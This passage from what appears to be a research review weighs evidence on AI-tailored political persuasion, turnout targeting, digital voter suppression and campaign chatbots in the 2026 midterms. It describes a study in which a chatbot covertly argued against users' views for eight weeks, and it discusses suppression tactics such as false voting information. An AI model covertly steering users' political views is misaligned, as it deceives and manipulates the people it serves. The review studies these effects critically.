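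In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly tailored ones. Tailored posts therefore raised about 23 percent more than generic ones.

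AI may have contributed little to this gain. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the human writers were behavioral science students and graduates in the first and ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves in the second. Participants in both experiments rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts as no more persuasive than its generic ones, and were no more likely to "like" them. But Caffier and colleagues found no significant sign that tailoring increased the money raised by human-written posts more than the money raised by GPT-4.5's, so AI's contribution remains uncertain.

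The design may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants saw all six posts together and divided a fixed sum among them. Participants who slightly preferred one post had to give less to the others, whereas a voter who receives a single leaflet has no other version to compare it with.

*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found a modest benefit from matching messages about climate change to the moral value each person cared about most. But most liberals and conservatives shared the same top value. If that is true of other issues, a generic message based on the shared value would suit most people, and a campaign that guessed voters' values from their party would often make its messages worse.

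### Tailored messages in real campaigns

Druckman describes research on whether persuasive targeting works as scarce and scattered, and field experiments are particularly rare. The few tests outside surveys help show whether tailored contact can work, but none isolates the gain from tailoring over a generic message.

Before the 2018 municipal election in Utrecht, the Netherlands, researchers visited people at home and asked which of six local issues mattered most to them. They later posted some of them a card about that issue, in the style of the Dutch Labour Party. After the election, people who had received a card put their likelihood of voting Labour at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 5.4 in a control group that received nothing. Reported votes did not show the same pattern. Seven of the 51 card recipients said they had voted Labour, as did six of the 35 or so people in the control group.

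The experiment included too few people to detect a realistic effect on votes. It also could not measure what tailoring adds, because nobody received a generic Labour card for comparison. Only 124 of the 1,550 people the researchers wrote to agreed to take part, so even a campaign willing to ask voters about their concerns in person would get answers from few of them.

Endres (2020), in *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior*, used the contact records of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign in two battleground states. The campaign had estimated voters' positions on issues and used these estimates to decide which issue to raise with each person. Endres compared the records with survey answers to see when the campaign had guessed correctly. Democrats contacted about an issue on which they agreed with Romney were less likely to support Obama and more likely to support Romney or not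 to vote. Messages on issues where they disagreed with Romney made little difference, and neither kind of message had much effect on Republicans.

This pattern is consistent with tailoring being effective, and it comes from a real campaign. But the campaign did not choose whom to contact at random. It may have picked Democrats who already seemed doubtful about Obama and might have moved away from him anyway. A randomized experiment in Kentucky's 2015 election for governor gives weaker support. Voters who disagreed with their party's candidate about the state's health insurance exchange were told where both candidates stood. Before the election, they were more likely to say they would vote for the other party, but there was little sign afterwards that they had. Voting records suggested that some had not voted at all.

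Canvassers can ask voters about their values instead of guessing them. Kalla, Levine and Broockman tested this approach in a field experiment, reported in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*. In conversations about abortion, 52 canvassers from the New England branch of Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organization, listened for the moral values each voter expressed and then made a case based on those values. Among the 1,034 voters in the experiment, the conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed opinions on policy.

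An earlier study had found that long conversations did not change attitudes to abortion, so fitting the argument to the voter's values may have made the difference. But the two studies involved different canvassers and voters, so comparing them is much less reliable than randomly assigning some voters to an untailored conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatbots told to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values were less persuasive than chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

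### The cost of a wrong guess

A campaign can send a tailored message to the wrong person, a mistake it can't make with a generic one. In the second hypothetical district above, tailoring does no better than sending everyone A if the campaign is wrong about the age group of a third of voters, and it does worse if the campaign is wrong about more of them.

Campaigns make mistakes at about this rate. The commercial voter files that the Pew Research Center compared were often wrong about people's party. Estimates of voters' positions on issues in the 2012 election were correct for 36 to 82 percent of people, depending on the issue and the state. A campaign could tailor its messages only for voters it is confident about and send everyone else the generic one. This would limit the losses but also the gain, because fewer people would receive a message that suits them.

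In a survey experiment, Hersh and Schaffner (2011) randomly varied a candidate's party and the group the candidate appealed to, such as union members, Latinos or religious conservatives. The appeals did little to increase support within the groups they were meant for. In the version published in 2013, Hersh and Schaffner concluded that voters who received an appeal meant for someone else penalized the candidate enough to cancel out the benefits.

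Not every wrong guess does this much harm. Endres found that mismatched messages from Romney had little effect on anyone, and GPT-4's messages about digital privacy worked as well when wrongly tailored as when correctly tailored. The damage probably depends on how obvious the mismatch is. A secular voter will notice an appeal to religious conservatives, but a reader may not realize that a message about data protection was written for someone younger.

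In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns could deliberately exploit people's dislikes. They asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between climate policy messages that randomly combined pledges and arguments. They used the most popular components to build one message for everyone, and trained a model to predict which combination each person would like. They then tested both approaches on a new sample.

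The single message raised support for net zero policies from 42 percent to about 52 percent. The tailored messages did better only among people who already favored climate action. Messages that the model predicted people would dislike lowered support more than messages it predicted they would like raised it. Sorace and colleagues conclude that this kind of tailoring is more useful for turning people against a policy than for winning them over. An opponent of net zero could, for instance, tell drivers about fuel taxes and homeowners about boiler bans.

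Attacks that show each person a different unpopular pledge are a plausible danger that most research on tailoring has overlooked. But like tailored positive messages, they should be compared with a good generic message. Showing everyone the same unpopular pledge might reduce support just as much, and the published results don't include that comparison.

### How large the gain is likely to be

The best estimate, from Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, is that AI adds about 5 percent to the effect of a generic message when it uses personal information to write messages or hold conversations. The estimate from Hackenburg and Margetts' written messages is a loss, with an upper limit of about a 14 percent gain. The gain was about 23 percent in one donation experiment and zero in the other. Most of this evidence falls between 0 and 25 percent. The true figure is more likely to be near the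 bottom of that range, because the largest experiment is also the most precise and its participants supplied better information than campaigns usually have.

The 70 percent gain that Tappin and colleagues found is above this range but may not contradict it. Their advertisements differed from one another, and their model used data on who responded to each. GPT-4 had no such data and tended to produce the same arguments for everyone. A campaign with one policy to promote, a varied set of advertisements and the money for a large test might gain much more than 25 percent. But it would also need an issue on which groups respond to different arguments, and Tappin and colleagues found this clearly on only one of two issues.

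In the hypothetical campaign from the first section, a better generic message won 250 votes from a list of 100,000 people. Tailoring would add about 12 votes if it made that message 5 percent more effective, 62 at 25 percent and 175 at 70 percent. Hewitt and colleagues' results imply that, if tests were perfectly accurate, using the best of ten generic advertisements could be about 80 percent more effective than using an average one. Most campaigns would gain more from testing generic messages properly than from tailoring them.

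Even the 175 votes would not all be due to AI. Tappin and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 with conventional advertisements and a prediction model that needed only one fact about each person, so a campaign could have used their method without a chatbot. AI would add more if it could predict, without such large tests, how different groups will respond. GPT-4 could not do so in 2023, and the newest models in these experiments date from early 2025. Later models may do better. Researchers could test this by asking them to choose between advertisements whose effects on each group are already known.

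## Turnout, where targeting has its best record

Targeting can help a campaign even when every voter gets the same message, and it has helped most in getting supporters to vote. Baldwin-Philippi says this is partly because the campaign is only asking people to do something they already favor.

Mobilization is also easier to measure, because the voter file shows who voted. A campaign can therefore learn which kinds of contact work, but only after the election. Donations give a similarly clear result within hours.

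Campaigns also have better data for these tasks. People who voted or donated before are likely to do so again, and supporters are easier to identify than persuadable voters.

### What the scores are worth

In *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, Nickerson and Rogers give a hypothetical fundraising example. A phone bank charges $4 per completed call, and the average call raises $10. If the campaign uses a score to halve the share of calls that go to people who give nothing, the average rises to $17.50, and the profit per call rises from $6 to $13.50.

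Actual gains from asking for money are harder to establish. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from users' Facebook feeds and detected no effect on donations, although nearly half of the presidential advertisements they removed had asked for them. The results rule out a gain of more than $2.50 per person over six weeks, but a smaller gain could still be profitable because showing somebody a few advertisements costs very little.

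Nickerson and Rogers compare using support scores to raise turnout with an older method. In the older method, a campaign asks voters whom they support and gets an answer from half of them. It then urges all known supporters to vote, along with everyone else in friendly precincts except known opponents. A campaign with support scores can instead contact likely supporters wherever they live.

The table applies their formulas to a precinct of 1,000 voters, split evenly between the parties, where contact raises turnout by 1 percentage point. Nickerson and Rogers assume that scores are right for 85 percent of voters in such a precinct. The last two rows use other levels of accuracy.

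| Method | Supporters added | Opponents added | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Scores, 85 percent accurate | 4.25 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Scores, 75 percent accurate | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Perfect scores | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Scores help most in evenly split precincts. Where nearly everyone supports the same candidate, both methods reach almost the same people. The gain also depends on how accurate the scores are. Scores that are 75 percent accurate do no better than the older method, and the best commercial voter file in Pew's comparison predicted party correctly for 76 percent of people. But the older method is expensive, and few campaigns can afford to question half the electorate.

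Nickerson and Rogers applied their assumptions to all 4,354 Florida precincts in the 2012 election and supposed that Obama's campaign reached half the people it targeted. By their calculation, targeting by score would have gained him 8,525 more votes than the older method, or 11 percent of his winning margin in the state. They did not measure how many votes the campaign actually gained.

They also estimate that persuasion scores could have gained 17,000 votes in Florida, twice their turnout estimate, but they assume that contact persuades 2 percent of voters. With Kalla and Broockman's average effect of 0.13 percentage points for late contact, the gain would be about 1,100 votes. The turnout estimate is more believable because some common kinds of contact raise turnout by a percentage point or more.

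Campaigns have changed whom they contact. Catalist, a company that supplies voter data to progressive groups, mapped its clients' contacts in Ohio over three presidential elections. In 2004 they mostly contacted likely Democrats, including many who were almost certain to vote anyway or almost certain not to. By 2008 they were concentrating on Democrats who might stay at home, and on reliable voters with middling support scores. The maps show that campaigns adopted the scores, but not how many votes this won. When The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could quantify the value that big data adds, he said no.

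### Doorsteps, letters and texts

Scores can only direct contact toward the right people. If the contact itself has no effect, better scores add no votes.

In 2013, Donald Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow pooled the results of American turnout experiments. Canvassing raised turnout by about 2.5 percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Conventional mail raised it by about 0.2 points among everyone on the mailing list, and mail that applied social pressure raised it by about 2.3 points.

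The best-known test of social pressure took place before a Michigan primary in August 2006. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to about 80,000 households. A letter that only called voting a civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. A letter that listed the household's own voting record raised it by almost 5 points. The most effective letter, which also listed the neighbors' records and promised an updated list after the election, raised turnout by 8.1 points, from 29.7 to 37.8 percent.

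This is much stronger evidence for tailoring than anything in persuasion research. Each household received different names and dates, and the tailored letters did far better than the generic one. But the personal data worked by showing people that somebody was checking whether they voted, not by revealing which arguments they would like. The method also doesn't need AI, since mail-merge software can copy a voting record into a letter.

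Campaigns have reasons not to send such letters to everyone. Many people resent them, and Baldwin-Philippi reports that some practitioners worry about the long-term effects of messages based on fear or shame. A primary is also a favorable setting for them, because so many occasional voters plan to stay home.

Text messages cost much less than letters or visits but have smaller effects. Katherine Haenschen and her colleagues tested them during the 2018 midterms with Vote.org, a nonprofit that encourages people to register and vote. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes the experiment, published in 2026. The experiment covered about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states, more than all other published text-message experiments combined. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per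 1,000 people.

The wording and timing of the texts made some difference. The more effective texts mentioned Election Day and the social side of voting, such as the fact that voting records are public. In 13 states, the researchers also varied whether texts encouraged people to vote early, on Election Day, or at either time. Texts that encouraged only early voting led people to vote sooner but did not increase the number who voted.

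If a campaign texts 100,000 people with the same effect, 250 more of them will vote. If 80 percent of them are supporters, and supporters and opponents respond equally, the campaign gains 200 votes and its opponent gains 50, a net gain of 150. If it texted people at random in an evenly divided district, it would have no net gain. So most of a turnout text's value to a party comes from targeting.

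### Online advertisements

Online advertisements give campaigns detailed control over whom they reach, but have a poor record on turnout. The largest test, *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023), studied an $8.9 million advertising campaign against Trump that Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, ran in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months, the campaign showed the average person in the treatment group 754 advertisements, far more exposure than in most field experiments.

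Acronym used scores to choose people who might vote for either candidate, were neither certain to vote nor certain to stay at home, and either had little interest in politics or were unlikely to have a college degree. About 1.7 million people in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group met these criteria. On average, the advertisements changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17.

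The effect on turnout differed slightly between the two candidates' likely supporters. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people with a 30 to 40 percent modeled chance of supporting Trump and fell by 0.3 points among those with a 60 to 70 percent chance. The decrease is not statistically significant by itself, but the 0.7-point difference between the groups is (P = 0.036). Some of the extra voters in the first group may have been Trump supporters, since about a third of that group probably preferred him.

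Acronym was trying to persuade people, and Aggarwal and colleagues could not see how anyone voted. Some Trump supporters may have stayed at home because the advertisements lowered their opinion of him, or they may have become less enthusiastic. The experiment still shows that a long, well-funded advertising campaign changed turnout little in a race that voters were already hearing a lot about.

Haenschen found a larger effect in an experiment with Facebook advertisements, but only for one message in certain places. Before the 2018 midterms, she worked with Progress Texas, a progressive group, to study 871,479 registered voters under 40 who rarely voted. She randomly assigned 40,000 people each to advertisements about abortion rights, health care, immigration and gun control, and the rest to a control group. The advertisements ran for seven weeks and reached a little over a third of the people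 assigned to them.

Taken together, the advertisements had no effect on turnout, but the ones about abortion rights raised it by 1.66 points in competitive congressional districts, mainly among women. Haenschen had planned to compare competitive districts with others, which makes the result more credible, but she looked at women separately only afterwards. She tested four messages and divided the voters in several ways, so the result needs to be repeated before a campaign relies on it.

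An earlier experiment provides some support for the finding about competitive districts. During a Dallas municipal election, Haenschen and Jay Jennings found that banner advertisements raised turnout among young voters by about half a percentage point, but again only where the race was close. Haenschen told Northeastern Global News (2022) that a campaign can't expect turnout to soar just because it spends $1 million on Facebook.

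Registering new voters online appears no easier. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (2024) reports three randomized trials in British elections. The ads reached many people and got many clicks, but did not increase registration among the groups they were meant to help.

### What AI could change

AI could improve campaigns' scores, but campaigns already have the most useful information. Nickerson and Rogers report that a voter's full turnout history, often covering more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in turnout than the old method of counting how many of the last four elections the person voted in. Further improvements to a model usually add less. In the evenly split precinct above, perfect scores would gain only 1.5 more votes per 1,000 people than scores that are 85 percent accurate. AI might help more by predicting whom a reminder will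 affect, but a campaign would need data from past experiments to train such a model.

AI might also help by timing messages better. The text-message experiment, which tested timing without AI, suggests that a badly timed prompt may change only the day people vote. Aggarwal and colleagues found their largest effects among early voters, but they had not planned that analysis and describe it as exploratory.

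A chatbot could also answer practical questions, such as where to vote or which documents to bring. This seems more promising than better wording, because an answer can help someone who wants to vote but doesn't know how. A 2019 field experiment in Wisconsin tested a mobilization chatbot, but the chatbot followed a script, so the experiment is a poor guide to language models that can handle questions nobody anticipated. A chatbot also helps only people who write to it, and a wrong answer about a deadline or polling place could lose the campaign a vote it already had.

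AI translation could let a small campaign write to voters in many languages. It would help most with people who can't easily read the campaign's usual messages, but the campaign would first have to know which language each of them prefers.

None of the above experiments on letters, texts or advertisements used a language model, so they cannot show how much AI would add. AI's effect on turnout should be easier to test than its effect on persuasion, because a campaign could send texts written by AI to half its list and texts written by people to the other half, then check the voter file to see who voted.

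Small improvements would still be hard to detect. Suppose an ordinary text raises turnout by 0.25 points and an AI-written one raises it by 0.30, in an election where about half the people on the list vote. A simple experiment would need almost 16 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If AI doubled the effect to 0.50 points, about 630,000 in each group would be enough. Using past turnout to improve the estimates would reduce both numbers, but a campaign could still pay for an AI tool for years without learning that it added nothing.

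### Discouraging the other side's voters

A campaign can also gain by persuading its opponent's supporters to stay at home. After 2016, Trump's campaign was accused of doing this with "dark posts", Facebook advertisements visible only to the people it chose. Their message to Black Americans was that Hillary Clinton was racist and did not deserve their support. Baldwin-Philippi points out that Trump made similar claims on Twitter and in a national advertisement, so people the campaign had not targeted could see the message too.

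The US Senate's intelligence committee reported that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts, also tried to reduce turnout among non-white voters. One of its advertisements posed as the work of a Black group and called for a boycott of the election. The agency aimed it at Facebook users interested in subjects such as Martin Luther King Jr. and African American history.

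Cambridge Analytica claimed that its "Do So!" campaign had swung the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago by discouraging young Black people from voting, according to *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025). Eldar and Hidir think the campaign probably affected turnout, but they give no measurement of the effect, and the firm exaggerated much of its other work.

Their own contribution is a mathematical model of why a campaign might advertise to its opponent's supporters even if it tells them nothing false. Political content makes people think about how strongly they prefer their candidate, and they vote only if the preference outweighs the trouble of voting. In one example, a supporter has a 73 percent chance of voting. Seeing some content will probably strengthen the supporter's preference and raise that chance to 81 percent, but one time in five it will weaken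 the preference and lower the chance to 40 percent. On average, the content slightly lowers turnout, so a campaign would rather show it to its opponent's supporters. The result depends on how the trouble of voting varies across the population, and if it varied differently, the campaign could do better by advertising to its own supporters.

Aggarwal and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on the size of such effects. They estimate that Acronym's advertising lowered turnout among likely Trump supporters by 0.3 points, and they consider it implausible that the roughly $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements could have decided the 2016 election through turnout. Acronym spent $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. At that price, $150,000 would buy the same amount of advertising for about 34,000 people, and a 0.3-point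 fall in turnout would keep about 100 of them at home. This calculation leaves out Russia's unpaid posts, which reached many more people.

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, report much larger effects. About 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign. Kim and colleagues identified 59,771 advertisements as voter suppression, all from groups that had not reported their campaign spending to the authorities. Non-white people in battleground states saw more of them, especially in counties where most residents were minorities. The researchers then checked who had voted, and weighted the people who had seen these advertisements and those who had not to match on 35 characteristics. They found that turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among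 people who had seen at least one.

Advertisers and Facebook's software chose who saw which advertisements, so this study was not an experiment. Their choice of audience can bias the comparison even if, as Kim and colleagues argue, people can't select themselves into seeing an advertisement. If advertisers aimed at people who already doubted that voting was worthwhile, those people might have stayed at home anyway. The gap was also not statistically significant in comparisons with people who saw only other political advertisements, or with people who saw none.

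Kim and colleagues calculate that the effect amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86 percent of roughly 250 million adults, so they appear to have assumed that every adult saw such an advertisement. For non-white voters in minority counties of battleground states, they estimate that turnout fell by 17.3 points, twice the size of the increase from Michigan's neighbor letters. A few Facebook advertisements are unlikely to have had so large an effect. The paper's evidence on who saw the advertisements is stronger than its evidence that they reduced turnout.

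In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026), Kim said that AI makes these findings more relevant to the 2026 midterms. AI would make it easier to write discouraging messages for many groups. But Acronym already had professional advertisements, detailed scores and $8.9 million, and it reduced turnout among likely Trump supporters very little, if at all.

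The study's definition of suppression also covers very different kinds of message. It includes calls for a boycott and false information about voting, but also advertisements that promote third-party candidates or attack a candidate from the voter's own side. Telling a left-wing voter that Clinton is too close to Wall Street may keep that person at home, but it is ordinary political argument, which the voter can weigh against other arguments.

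False information about when, where or how to vote works differently, because it can stop committed supporters from voting without changing their opinion of anyone. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Clinton's supporters that they could avoid the line and vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Acronym's small effect is a poor guide to how many people such a trick could keep from voting, because its advertisements gave people reasons to oppose Trump and did not mislead them about how to vote. Researchers can't ethically test such a trick directly, because they would have to deceive voters about a real election.

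## Whether the effects survive in a real campaign

In the experiments that found large effects from chatbots, researchers paid people to take part. A voter who gets a text from a campaign hasn't agreed to take part and can delete it after a glance. Any estimate of AI's uplift therefore depends heavily on the field discount, the share of a survey effect that survives in a real campaign. So far, experts have had to guess that share.

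Much of the effect is probably lost before a conversation starts. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, predicts in The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people outside experiments to engage with these chatbots at all. Those who do may not stay long. The median conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will give a campaign that much time during an ordinary day.

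Voters also hear from several campaigns at once, while participants in most survey experiments hear one side. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) quotes a woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who sends them. In an election both parties can buy a chatbot, and if they reach the same voters, much of the persuasion will cancel out.

Voters also have more reason to distrust a campaign's chatbot, since they know whose side it is on. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade less when people know they are meant to persuade. The experiment used 60 British policy positions, chosen because chatbots had argued for them successfully before.

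Finally, persuasion fades. If conversations with voters lose their effect as quickly as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did, a campaign that texts people in early October will lose more than half of the effect by election day. The campaign could wait until the last week, but voters are harder to persuade by then.

### The same people in a survey and in ordinary use

Psychologists have known about this gap since at least 1959, when Carl Hovland tried to reconcile the large effects found in experiments with the small ones found in surveys of ordinary audiences. More recently, Thad Kousser and colleagues analyzed a field experiment in Texas from the 2024 presidential election. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the information campaign failed to raise conservative voters' turnout or their general confidence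 in elections. Similar messages had done very well in recent survey experiments.

Comparisons like this mix the effect of the setting with differences between the people and the messages. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, avoided part of this problem by testing both kinds of persuasion on people from the same pool. They built a chatbot platform that worked like ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but one of them also had a single conversation during the final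 survey with a chatbot that argued openly about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The table shows how much of the gap remains after allowing for people who never heard the covert arguments.

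| Treatment and people measured | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 |
| Covert arguments, everyone assigned to them | 0.034 |
| Covert arguments, people who received them | 0.068 |
| The same, if an opening arose in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |

Many people never received the message. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks it had raised it with only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the platform, but four in ten users still never encountered the subject. This lack of exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the gap. The remaining factor of five comes from people who received the arguments but changed their views much less than those in the open conversation.

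One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Another is that people had time to forget the arguments. The last row of the table fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because Velez and colleagues chose that group after the fact, based on what users happened to discuss.

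Chen and colleagues suggested that whoever controls an AI assistant could influence people without having to attract their attention first. This experiment suggests that getting people's attention would still be an obstacle, because they seldom raise politics with an assistant. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform concerned the midterm elections. Users also noticed the covert arguments. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

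Applying the tenfold gap to a campaign's own chatbot would be a mistake. Such a chatbot would argue openly, as in the conversation that had the large effect, but voters would have to choose to talk to it, and the experiment didn't test whether they would. The experiment also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and it measured opinions on a policy that few politicians discuss, which would probably move more than votes for a well-known candidate.

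### Canvassing by chatbot

In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to what a campaign would do. They built a social media agent to reduce prejudice against transgender people, using scripts based on those from the original deep canvassing experiment in South Florida. The software identified what a person was writing about and replied with a suitable prewritten message, so it was much less flexible than a modern chatbot.

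After Offer-Westort and colleagues adjusted for differences between the treatment and control groups, the effects were positive and statistically significant. But people dropped out of the two groups at different rates. The researchers calculated the range of effects possible under different assumptions about the people who left, and the range included zero.

Dropout matters because a conversation can drive away the people who dislike its message. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with about 1,400 Americans and compared them with a control group of similar size that had no conversation. In the conversation group 12.2 percent quit, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. If opinions follow a bell curve and the extra people who quit were the ones most opposed to transgender rights, those who stayed would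 average about 0.2 standard deviations more supportive than the control group, even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody.

Crabtree and colleagues found effects of between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations. Dropout is unlikely to explain all of the effect, since they measured people's views beforehand and the results remained after several adjustments. A week later, though, the effects were much weaker. Dropout would also be a bigger problem in a campaign, because voters have less reason than these survey participants to stay in a conversation they dislike.

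In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues gave the control group a conversation too, about smartphones, which makes unequal dropout less likely. Among 1,108 Americans, talking with the AI about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the original effect remained.

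In the most successful conversations, the AI typically asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person admitted to having none, and the AI told a story about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict a change of mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the opposite for policy issues, where facts worked best. But Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign people to hear stories or facts, and people who were already willing to reconsider may have been readier to answer the AI's questions.

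These effects are small, about the size of the larger ones that human canvassers achieved in Kalla and Broockman's three field experiments. If AI could do as well as the canvassers with real voters, the result would be important because AI could hold far more conversations. So far, the evidence that it can comes mostly from surveys and concerns prejudice rather than votes.

### How voters judge a campaign that uses AI

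A campaign could also lose support by using a chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them. The description randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

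The table shows how much using AI instead of a person changed the answers, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Threat to the person's freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.55 | 0.48 |

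All of these differences are statistically significant except those in the first row. People thought worse of a campaign that used AI, but they were as willing to talk to its chatbot as to a human campaigner. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

The penalty may therefore fall mainly on the campaign's reputation. Far more people receive a text than answer it, so a chatbot could win over a few of the people who reply while annoying many who don't. An experiment that measured only the people who replied would miss that damage.

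Trying to persuade people had its own negative effect, making the contact seem more threatening to their freedom by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two negative effects to make each other worse. They found no sign of this in the US, and on several measures in the UK the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two.

Participants in this study imagined a campaign message rather than receiving one. People who dislike AI in principle may not mind a chatbot that answers their question quickly. Participants may also be less willing to reply to a real text than they told the researchers. The study is better evidence about how voters would react to news that a campaign uses AI than about how many would respond to its chatbot.

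### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns used such chatbots in the 2026 midterms without waiting for better evidence. According to NPR, a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. The first text is short, introducing the sender and asking a question to start a conversation.

The firms that sell these systems include Convos, Vector Political and Akillion. Convos trains its chatbot on the candidate's website, past remarks and favorite talking points, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Voters can text the number again at any time before the election. Subtext, which sells a similar product with Akillion, advertises that the product needs no manual oversight. Some older texting companies consider this reckless. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive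 groups, told NPR that people can get a chatbot to say horrific things in the candidate's voice.

Convos said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of more than 100 in 2026. Many customers prefer not to be named, so nobody outside the industry knows how common the practice became. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to use it so that more voters would feel heard.

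The most detailed figures come from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political. He said that by July the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. His firm sells the service, and NPR didn't report any independent check of his figures.

Taken at face value, the figures still suggest that a chatbot reaches few people. One conversation for every 80 to 125 texts is a rate of about 1 percent. Chen and colleagues got almost the same rate when they offered Facebook users a dollar to chat. The share of people who talked to Vector's chatbot may be higher, since some people probably received several texts. The reply rate is higher, at 5 to 10 percent, but many replies may be insults or requests to stop.

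Chatbots may do better with people who have already chosen to use them. Resistbot is a service that helps people write to their representatives by text. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout* (Mann 2020) found that a reminder to vote, with information about polling places, raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. The 2018 texts from Vote.org raised turnout by 0.25 points. The elections and messages differed, but people probably pay more attention to a service they signed up for. A candidate's most loyal contacts are mostly supporters, so that attention would help a campaign more with turnout than with persuasion.

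Getting a first reply may also become harder. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore political texts and that iPhones can now filter them out of the main inbox. The startup's representative said that some people have longer conversations when they know they are talking to an AI, but called this anecdotal. A few states already require campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to an AI, so it would be useful to know whether this is true.

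Andrew Missey, who builds such a tool, argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that campaigns should pay less attention to reach and more to engagement and the quality of conversations. Those measures would show whether people like talking to the chatbot, but a campaign could improve them without gaining a vote, for example by having long, lively conversations with people who already support it.

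### What is known since the election

By early December 2026, nobody had published a randomized test of whether AI conversations or AI-tailored messages changed votes in the midterms. The first reviews relied on interviews and expert opinion. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a meeting of researchers held just before the vote and concludes that fundamental questions remain about how reliable and effective the technology is.

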